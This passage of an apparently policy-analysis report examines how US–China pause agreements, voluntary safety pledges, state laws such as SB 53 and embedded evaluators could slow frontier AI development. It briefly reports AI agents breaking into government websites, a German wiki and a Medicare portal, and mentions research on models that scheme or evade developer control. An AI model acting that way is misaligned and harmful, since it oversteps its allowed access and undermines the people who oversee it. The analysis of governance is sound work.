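The group therefore recommends that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then "try very hard" to negotiate. The agreement could be Plan S, the halt proposed by MIRI, or the group's own Plan A. Under Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume in 2040. During the pause, both countries declare their computing power, inspectors count chips and check data centres, and all training takes place in audited clusters.

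If the Chinese government seems determined to race whatever happens, the group's fallback, Plan B, is for the United States to resume development as slowly as it can without losing to China, while trying to slow China down. This is close to Amodei's advice. The group and Amodei still disagree about what to do first and about whether a year or two of alignment research would be enough, and nobody has evidence that could settle the second question.

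Lifland and colleagues originally expected an international agreement to come before strict domestic regulation. By August 2026 they thought it might be better to start with domestic regulation and widen it later, which would make a partial coalition the first stage of a larger one.

### What happens if the leading country pauses alone

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models restraint between two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it is fast while the gap is wide and fades as the gap closes. If the leader halts, and the follower's own research moves at a constant speed, the follower catches up after

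T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + u)

months, where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month and u is the ratio of copied progress to the follower's own at the moment the leader stops. A follower that copies a lot slows down sharply when there is little left to copy.

The AI Futures Project guesses that such a follower would need 12 months to catch a halted leader. To match that guess, Gan has to assume that 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from copying. Nobody has measured the real share, and how long the leader can pause before being caught depends heavily on it. The table keeps the lag at six months and changes only the share that comes from copying.

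| Share of the follower's progress that comes from copying | Speed of its own research compared with the leader's | Months to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 |

Parrack estimates that American research is only 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. A Chinese lab would then move at about 0.53 of the American speed, four times as fast as Gan assumes. Going by the table, it would catch up in roughly seven months. Although Parrack argues for pacing, someone who accepts this estimate should expect less time for a pause.

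Gan uses the 12-month figure to calculate the probability that either country causes a catastrophe under several American policies while the follower races. The last two columns are based on opposite assumptions about what happens after the first country builds AI that outperforms the best experts. Either it uses that AI to end the danger from the other country as well, or the other country keeps going until it has built such AI too.

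| What the leader does | Risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Risk if both countries finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves research chips into safety | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all its chips to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Limits capability research to 5% of chips and gives 25% to safety | 41% | 86% |
| Takes chips from customers to give 25% to safety, with no slowdown | 57% | 99% |
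| Uses only older models for research | 87% | 97% |
| Slows down whenever the monthly hazard reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |

A leader that pauses alone for a year and works on safety cuts the risk from 80 to 29 per cent in the more hopeful case. If the follower paused too, the risk would be 27 per cent, so in this scenario Chinese participation adds little to a one-year pause. Its main benefit is that it makes a longer pause possible, because a leader that waits alone for more than 12 months falls behind. A two-year joint pause lowers the risk to 7 per cent, and a three-year one to 2.3 per cent.

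These risk levels again start from the AI Futures Project's figure of 75 per cent, so comparisons between them are more useful than the levels themselves. The levels also depend on the speed of progress. If the whole period takes 36 months instead of 18, the best unilateral pause leaves a risk of 49 per cent, compared with 87 per cent in a race.

The last two rows of the table count against some current proposals. Like the delay Gan tested, Anthropic's waiting period and the longer one that Amodei wants in law make researchers use older models for a while. When Gan considers the leader alone, the delay lowers the risk from 75 to 68 per cent. When a follower is racing, it raises the total risk from 80 to 87 per cent, because it slows the leader most in the late, dangerous months, when the follower can draw almost level. Gan tested only one length of delay, so the result may not hold for a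 short one, but it is a good reason to prefer early restraint to late restraint while China stays outside.

A coalition can also slow down too much. In Gan's model of a single country, the common rule that suited competing labs best left 0.06 per cent of computing power for capability research. With a foreign rival, that rule would let the rival overtake the leader after about 14 months. The leader needs to keep capability research at about 0.85 per cent of computing power or more to stay ahead. With an ordinary amount of safety work, the risk is lowest when that share is 2.5 per cent.

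Being overtaken might matter less than it sounds. In Gan's main scenario, the leader waits for three years and falls behind the follower. After restarting, the original leader still builds top-expert-dominating AI first, in month 40, because the follower has nobody left to copy and does its own research slowly. Bauschard asks Amodei whether the world would be safe in the meantime.

The risk is much higher in the column where both countries finish. There, the leader's pause lowers it only from 99 to 94 per cent, because the follower goes on to build the same dangerous systems with half as much safety progress. The risk after the pause is 62 per cent if the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader does at full speed, and 47 per cent if it instead adds half of the leader's safety progress to its own. Publishing safety research in a form that Chinese developers can use may therefore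 matter more than the pause itself.

Better security also helps. Halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader extends the longest possible pause from 12 to about 15 months and lowers the risk from 29 to 18 per cent in the hopeful case. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, lowers the risk only to 24 per cent. Gan does not estimate what either measure would cost, so these figures alone cannot show which is the better policy.

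### How long an agreement with China could hold

Gan also asks when two countries would keep an agreement that either could secretly break. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 points if both pause, 1 if both race, 3.2 if it races while the other pauses, and 0.6 if it pauses while the other races. Without inspections both will race, since racing earns more points whatever the other country does.

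Inspections change this if they can expose cheating while the other country still has time to respond. That country then restarts its own research, and the cheating country gets 1 point instead of 3.2. A 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough to remove the advantage of cheating, which then earns an average of about 2.5 points (0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2), the same as complying.

The agreement becomes harder to sustain over time because both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a follower that starts to cheat later catches up faster. Catching up would take 12 months if it cheated at the start, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors have to work increasingly fast to give the same protection, and in the main example, inspections cost more than the 1.5 points each country gains from the agreement after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends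 this period to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes any agreement impossible. If both countries also promise to do the same amount of safety research, and inspectors can confirm it, the agreement can last 25.5 months.

Gan chose the points and the monitoring costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The direction is more reliable, and it is a problem for Plan A's intended five-year pause. Such an agreement would need cheap inspections from the start, or limits on new chips to keep the response time from shrinking.

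The closer the two countries are in AI, the harder an agreement becomes. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for any agreement at the assumed monitoring cost. This somewhat supports Anthropic's view that a deal is easier while the United States has far more chips.

### Whether restraint makes China likelier to join

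The record on safety practices is fairly encouraging, because Western companies can apparently influence Chinese practice without a shared agreement. Chinese companies adopted much of the Seoul text within seven months, although most of them never signed it. Singer sees this as part of a pattern in which China launches its own version of an international idea before or instead of joining the original. For example, China announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the declaration of the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023.

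Nobody knows whether the same would happen with the pace of AI development. No American company has paused for more than a few weeks, so China has not yet seen the kind of signal that the AI Futures Project recommends. China might also misread a pause as weakness. Asia Times reported that when Washington sought talks on AI in the summer of 2026, Chinese state media and commentators attributed the request to fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, and expected more American controls to follow.

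In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) doubt that setting a good example will be enough. They argue that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" and to drop that threat in exchange for a mutual slowdown. Chips are the obvious target, since China still depends on foreign technology for the best ones.

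Gan's example supports the first half of this. If the leader would win 60 instead of 50 per cent of the strategic control in an open race, the follower has less to gain from an agreement that preserves those shares, and cooperation lasts less than three months instead of almost nineteen. An agreement that freezes a large American advantage is therefore fragile. Pressure could help by making the race less attractive to China. But it works as a bargaining tool only if the United States would relax it in return, and people who want export controls to keep the lead may not be willing to trade them away.

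During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes matching statements from both sides, except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. The channel does not slow any developer down, but it could be valuable after an accident. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese government system, as OpenAI's agents did with government websites in the United States and Australia, Beijing would need a quick way to learn that the break-in was not a deliberate attack.

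Western pacing probably did not cause these talks. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* described the plans in July, two months before the heads of American companies endorsed a slower pace. One analyst it quoted expected the sides to start by defining basic terms, such as "frontier model".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and discussed superintelligence without defining it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the clearest result, an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This widens an earlier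 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi about nuclear weapons. Nobody announced a limit on the speed of AI development.

EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control. Xi's statement does not bind China, and a country that is behind has an interest in slowing the leader. Still, his statement makes it hard to blame Beijing alone for the lack of an agreement.

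The United States tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the disputes that remained open. The meeting went ahead anyway, which suggests that new restrictions need not end the talks. There is no public sign that Washington offered to loosen the limits in exchange for slower development, so the episode provides little evidence about whether Salib's trade would work.

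### Which risks Western practice lowers anyway

Some dangers come from Western companies themselves, and Western safety practices reduce these whatever China does. The best example is the accidents of 2026. According to Parrack, OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents, which among other things took over a German software wiki and entered a non-public Medicare portal in Australia. Better containment at OpenAI could have prevented this, whether or not Chinese developers had signed a safety agreement.

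Western commitments can also reduce the risk of losing control of the most advanced system, as long as that system is American. In Gan's scenario of an all-out race, the leader's systems account for 67 of the 80 percentage points of risk and the follower's for 13. If the leader limits research to 5 per cent of its chips and devotes a quarter of its chips to safety, its share falls to 11 points. The follower's share rises to 31, because the race lasts longer and the leader is less likely to cause a catastrophe first. The total still falls by about half, to 42 points, so the Western effort is worthwhile even though most of the remaining risk is in China.

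The same goes for the theft of American models, which better security makes harder.

Misuse is different because it depends on the least guarded model. Chinese developers are especially strong in open models, which anyone can download and modify. Singer mentions an early DeepSeek model whose safeguards users could easily bypass. If Wang's estimate of the gap is right, Western safeguards on a new dangerous ability give defenders six to nine months before a comparable Chinese model is available.

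Western practice has even less influence over accidents inside Chinese labs. It can reduce them only if Chinese developers adopt safety methods that others have published or the Chinese government requires them. Promises by companies, Western or Chinese, also don't limit what the US or Chinese government deliberately does with AI. The two governments have so far agreed only that humans should take part in military decisions.

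## Whether voluntary norms become law

A law can bind developers that would never sign a pledge, so a partial agreement could reduce risk well beyond its members if legislators later adopted its content. Supporters of such agreements expect this to happen, while critics expect pledges to delay legislation.

The supporters are right only if a pledge makes a law earlier, stronger or more likely. The law must also change what somebody does, either by binding a developer that didn't make the pledge or by holding a member to a promise it would otherwise have dropped. A law's resemblance to an earlier pledge is easy to check, but it doesn't establish these conditions, which depend on what legislators would have done anyway.

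Published safety frameworks best support the argument that voluntary norms become law. Anthropic and OpenAI each had one by the end of 2023, the Seoul signatories promised to publish them in May 2024, and California law has required them since January 2026.

### From company policy to statute

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, but it gives few details of how. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 provides them. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, 13 independent experts drew up the Code, and the duties on severe risks apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Signing the Code is voluntary and gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act.

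The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) stays close to the Seoul promise. A signatory writes a safety and security framework, sets criteria for the risks it will accept, and goes ahead with a model only if the risks meet those criteria. As at Seoul, the company sets the limit itself, but it must now explain its choice to a regulator.

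California's first attempt, SB 1047, went well beyond anything the companies had jointly promised. The bill, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required safety protocols before training, a way to shut models down, and third-party audits. It would also have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, whose final report in June 2025 emphasised transparency. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that this report gave Wiener the go-ahead to write its findings into a narrower bill, SB 53, which became law that September.

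SB 53's main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have revenues above $500 million a year. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects its model weights. The Seoul signatories had already promised most of this.

SB 53 does not require companies to promise to pause. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company that finds a catastrophic risk in its own model has no duty under the law to reduce it. This is true of the statute itself, but a company must follow its own framework, so if the framework promises a pause, carrying on breaks the law. The company can still remove that promise by rewriting the framework, as long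 as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to amend it to resemble California's law, and the amendments removed the ban. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

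| Text | Who is covered | What a developer must do if a model is too dangerous | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Anthropic | pause until safeguards are ready | none |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 signatories | not develop or deploy the model | none |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | companies that sign | go ahead only if the risk meets the company's own criteria | fines under the AI Act |
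| SB 53, 2025 | large frontier developers | follow its own framework, whatever that requires | up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, as amended | large frontier developers | follow its own framework, whatever that requires | up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

American legislators have made the promise enforceable, but only after removing its strongest part. The penalties are also small. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that SB 53's main duties cover, and a negligible share of Google's. European fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

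### How much legislators took from the companies

There is unusually direct evidence that California borrowed from voluntary norms. In its findings, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledges that major developers have "already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks". It adds that reporting has to be mandatory and standardised because not all developers report enough.

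The bill also moved towards the companies' practice as it advanced. An earlier version required a "safety and security protocol" that described a developer's testing procedures "in specific detail". The final version instead requires a "frontier AI framework" that describes how the developer "approaches" a list of subjects. A California Assembly committee analysis describes an amendment that would have required yearly third-party audits of developers, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Legislators dropped this requirement before the bill became law.

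Supporters used the voluntary commitments as an argument for the bill. The Senate Rules Committee's analysis, *SB 53* (September 2025), quotes a letter from the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, and its allies. They called the bill's frameworks "in line with voluntary commitments that companies have already made" and its demands "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". The sponsors had good reason to make the bill look undemanding, but legislators evidently found the argument acceptable, since the Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 7. Anthropic endorsed it on similar grounds, according to Brookings, an American think tank. Several business associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, still opposed it.

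The evidence on the European Code shows overlap with company practice more than borrowing from it. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* paired each safety measure in the third draft with relevant passages from the frameworks and model reports of more than a dozen companies. A regulator can conclude from this that the measures are familiar to the industry, but not that the drafters took them from those documents.

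The underlying duty in the EU's AI Act did not come from the Seoul agreement, because the EU's governments gave the Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day the companies announced their commitments in Seoul. Wiener had introduced SB 1047, with its mandatory protocols, three months earlier. Company policies from 2023 could have influenced both texts, but individual companies wrote those policies on their own.

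The Seoul commitments probably made a later and smaller contribution. By the summer of 2025 most leading Western developers had a safety framework, partly because they had promised one, so a legislator could call the practice an industry standard. That would have been hard if only two or three companies had written one. If this helped SB 53 become law after SB 1047 had failed, the agreement made a weak law more likely. But SB 53 also followed the veto and the experts' report, and it left out the strictest clauses. Any of these could have been enough to explain why it succeeded.

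California's SB 53 then influenced New York's RAISE Act, mostly by giving New York a reason to make its version milder. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts. Hochul's office presented the RAISE Act as building on SB 53, although New York had passed its own framework requirement before California did.

### What happened to companies that refused in Europe

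Europe offers the clearest example of a law applying to a company that had refused the voluntary version. Meta declined to sign the Code in July 2025, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and described other parts, especially the copyright rules, as harmful to innovation. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the whole Code.

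Refusing to sign did not exempt either company from the Act. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. A company that hasn't signed must show its compliance another way, and the European Commission, which supervises these developers, warned that it might ask such companies for more information. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Meta therefore has the same legal obligations as the signatories, but with more paperwork and less certainty.

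Supporters of partial agreements want the process to end this way. The outcome is weaker evidence that an agreement was necessary, because the Act would have bound Meta even if no voluntary framework had existed. The Code adds a detailed account of good practice that the Commission can compare with Meta's methods. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations elsewhere.

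Meta had also made the Seoul promise the year before. Its refusal shows that a company may accept a norm as a pledge and reject nearly the same norm when a regulator will hold it to account. xAI, by contrast, accepted the one chapter that matched its Seoul promise.

### Amodei's five principles

The companies' proposals for 2027 go much further than published frameworks. In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei called for federal legislation built on five principles, which Stanton (2026) sets out in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. The table compares these principles with what companies already do and what American law requires.

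| Principle | Voluntary practice so far | American law so far |
|---|---|---|
| A risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | several developers publish frameworks and risk reports | partly covered by SB 53 |
| Mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, with a government power to block a model | developers admit outside testers when they choose to | none |
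| Embedded evaluators at every frontier company | Anthropic has begun | none |
| A speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement | Anthropic waits 14 days | none |
| A limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry | none | none |

There are fewer precedents towards the bottom of the table, where the proposals concern pace. Amodei presents Anthropic's own measures as a demonstration of the principles and hopes to formalise them over time. He argues for a law on the grounds that no one should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because one company's defection could put the public at risk even if all the others behaved safely. This weakest-link argument implies that a partial agreement is at best a step towards a law.

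Amodei had asked for less a few months earlier. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June he wanted mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72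 hours of finishing their assessment.

The numbers come almost unchanged from SB 53, which shows how easily the details of one law pass into the next. California uses them to define which risks a developer must assess and report, but Anthropic's draft would use them to restrict the government, which could not act against a model until the danger was both that large and imminent. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) writes that the draft would arguably have made it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release, and that passing it could forestall stronger rules.

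Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put the company's published framework into legislative language and did not contain everything the company wanted. He wrote that because the ideas about pacing were so new, the company was still working out whether they could become policy. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* but is unconvinced, arguing that a company that circulates a bill is showing what it would settle for.

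The draft would also have overridden some state laws. By the end of November Amodei was writing that a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also opposed weakening companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. The change matters because a federal law that copied a voluntary norm and cancelled stricter state laws could leave developers with fewer duties than before.

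### A standards body and the bills in Congress

Some companies are trying to turn voluntary norms into common rules without waiting for Congress. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed an American-led body that would vet frontier models before release and, if necessary, slow the whole industry (Constantin 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He based the proposal on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

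By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors (Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies first wanted federal oversight but went ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Nobody has announced what enforcement powers the body will have. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold (2026)) cites a report that Mark Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea, so Meta may well stay out.

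The comparison with FINRA makes the plan look stronger than it is. Federal law obliges most brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. A firm that FINRA expels loses most of its business. Without a similar law, a developer that dislikes the new authority's standards can ignore them. Similarly, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, says in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside evaluators can find faults but can't change a company's behaviour unless something obliges the company to fix them.

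The authority could still affect outsiders through SB 53, which requires each large developer's framework to describe how the company approaches "industry-consensus best practices". If the authority's standards came to count as such practices, Meta would have to address them in its framework even if it had not joined. This would require no new legislation, but the pressure would be mild because Meta could still explain why it did things differently.

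The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the summer of 2026. Rubio-Licht reports that it would require developers to embed outside evaluators in their development process, and that OpenAI supports it. Their earlier draft, in June, would have suspended state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

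The prospects for federal AI legislation have improved since September, when Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus and a president opposed to regulation. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. Their Senate leaders promise to make AI a top priority. But Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the administration would veto anything Congress passed. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so a bill would need many Republican votes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may be willing to support one, having seen the consequences of inaction.

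### Whether the agreements caused the laws

Legislators may only be writing into law what the signatories already do. California's record fits this well, because legislators kept the requirement to publish a framework but dropped the audits and the ban on dangerous releases. The American developers likely to meet SB 53's thresholds, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, had all signed at Seoul, so the law brought in no important American outsider. Its definitions don't exclude Chinese developers, but California would struggle to enforce the law against a company that does no business there.

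A law that only copies voluntary commitments can still reduce risk, because it stops members from dropping out. In the example with four developers whose risks add up, the total yearly risk is 3.9 per cent if all four keep their promises and 7.8 per cent if two of them abandon theirs. A law that added no new requirements but made those two keep their promises would halve the risk. SB 53 provides only part of this protection, since a company can rewrite its framework. After the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and the law's main requirement for such a change was a published explanation.

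Limits on pace have no history comparable to that of frameworks, which had existed at many companies for two years before California required them. Anthropic's waiting period, the only one known, dates from November. Developers have a stronger reason to want a law on pace than one on reporting, because no developer falls behind by waiting if all must wait. But legislators who worry about China have more reason to refuse a limit on pace than a reporting duty. To address that concern, Amodei proposes combining domestic regulation with export controls, tighter security and a crackdown on distillation.

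Public alarm may also explain both the pledges and the laws. The release of ChatGPT caused widespread concern in 2023, and the White House commitments and the first serious bills followed. In 2026 the Hugging Face attack prompted that autumn's promises, and in November voters who were, in Parthasarathy's words, "unhappy about AI" elected the Congress that may now legislate. If alarm was the common cause, legislators might have acted just as soon without the pledges.

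Comparing clauses within the same bill can help separate these explanations, since public alarm is the same for every clause. If clauses with a voluntary precedent survive more often than clauses without one, alarm alone cannot explain the difference. The evidence from SB 53 is mixed. The framework requirement survived and the audits did not, as one would expect if precedent mattered. But whistleblower protections also survived, although they appear in neither the 2023 nor the Seoul commitments. They were in early versions of the bill, before Wiener added the framework requirement. The clauses that failed were also the most expensive for companies, so cost may have mattered more than precedent.

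Legislators' drafting papers or interviews with their staff would be better evidence. The agreement would deserve some credit if they showed that a sceptical member accepted frameworks because companies already had them. They might instead show that companies had pledged only what they expected the law to demand, which would mean the expected law had shaped the pledges. Something like this second case may be happening with embedded evaluators. The House bill dates from July 2026 and Anthropic's commitment from September, so the legislative proposal came before the pledge if the bill required embedded evaluators from the start.

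The next Congress will provide a clearer test, because companies already practise some of Amodei's principles much more than others. If public alarm stays high and Congress requires embedded evaluators after several developers have adopted them, but rejects the industry-wide speed limit that nobody has tried, that would support the view that voluntary adoption makes legislation more likely. The speed limit's greater burden would again be a rival explanation, however. A waiting period would be a more informative test, because it is also burdensome but a few companies could adopt it first. If OpenAI and Google matched Anthropic's 14 days and Congress then required a waiting period, supporters would have their first example of a voluntary limit on pace becoming binding.

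It would also be useful to know whether signing a pledge influences the law beyond the effect of what companies do in practice. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed in December 2026 to the Dumfries House Principles, ten broad principles for responsible development. If legislators take nothing from such pledges but continue to borrow from companies' visible practices, a developer that wants to influence the law should focus more on its practices than on pledges.

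## Whether a few developers can show that a safety practice is feasible

A company's visible practices can also influence its rivals without legislation. Supporters of partial agreements hope that a successful example will eventually persuade even companies that haven't signed to follow it.

The first developer to adopt a practice can show that it is technically possible, how much it costs, and that a company can keep its customers and investors while following it. Showing that the practice makes AI safer takes separate evidence.

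What an outsider needs to learn depends on why it has held back. A developer that doesn't know how to monitor its agents needs a working method. If it knows the method but fears the expense, it needs a figure, such as OpenAI's estimate of how much computing power its extended monitoring takes. If it fears losing customers, it needs to see a company in a similar position adopt the practice and survive. This is the hardest to show, because a developer in fourth place can reasonably think that only the leader can afford an expensive practice. An outsider that thinks the danger is exaggerated has no reason to adopt even a feasible practice unless staff, customers or the law make it worthwhile.

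### The race to the top

Anthropic has made this kind of example part of its strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". In his November essay, he describes a company that shows responsible practices are possible and relies on "market-like forces" to make rivals match them. Rivals can adopt the safety techniques the company publishes, its practices attract talented people they also want to hire, and its published risk analyses help the public oversee the whole industry. This strategy is different from rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

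When people join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen the same happen with customers and the media.

If Amodei is right, a rival may copy a practice before it knows how burdensome the practice is, because it has learned that it loses recruits without it. But Amodei names no practice that spread this way, and he sees the process only from Anthropic's side. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much recruits care about it. The mechanism also works only on companies that compete for the same people, so it would have little effect on a developer that hires mostly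 in another country.

Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that its lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better practices, which is a bad bargain if even the best practices are inadequate. Another difficulty is that, although the leader may have the most influence over its rivals, a company in second or third place would provide better evidence that the practice is feasible for an ordinary competitor.

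### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators are the best case for testing these ideas, because Anthropic and OpenAI's chief executive both promised on 12 September 2026 to admit them. Weaker versions existed before then. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning text. Four leading developers therefore already knew that outsiders could examine unreleased models.

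Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, explains why evaluators want more than that in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that checking a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the most severe risks may appear while a company is using a model internally, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

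Anthropic acted on its promise six days later by announcing a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started to give a METR team employee-like access.

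EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR evaluators have company equipment and desks, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in certain predefined categories, and it decides for itself what belongs in those categories.

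METR published its first major assessment on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on subjects such as training and staff numbers. They had started on 12 August, a month before Amodei's pledge, so the pledge partly formalised what was already happening.

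METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although the evaluators would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This gave the public important information, and some people responded by calling for new regulation of recursive self-improvement. But readers cannot check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

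In the spring pilot, by contrast, METR reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. Deeper access may have given the evaluators more secrets to protect. If so, better access will not necessarily make reports more informative to the public, or to an outsider deciding whether to follow.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. For an agreement on pace, dropping this check may matter more than the redactions. Amodei called embedded evaluators "the key step" for verifying pacing commitments, and one of the main pacing proposals, the cap on research computing power, depends on the figure that the check would have examined.

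In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. During the assessment, one team member received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

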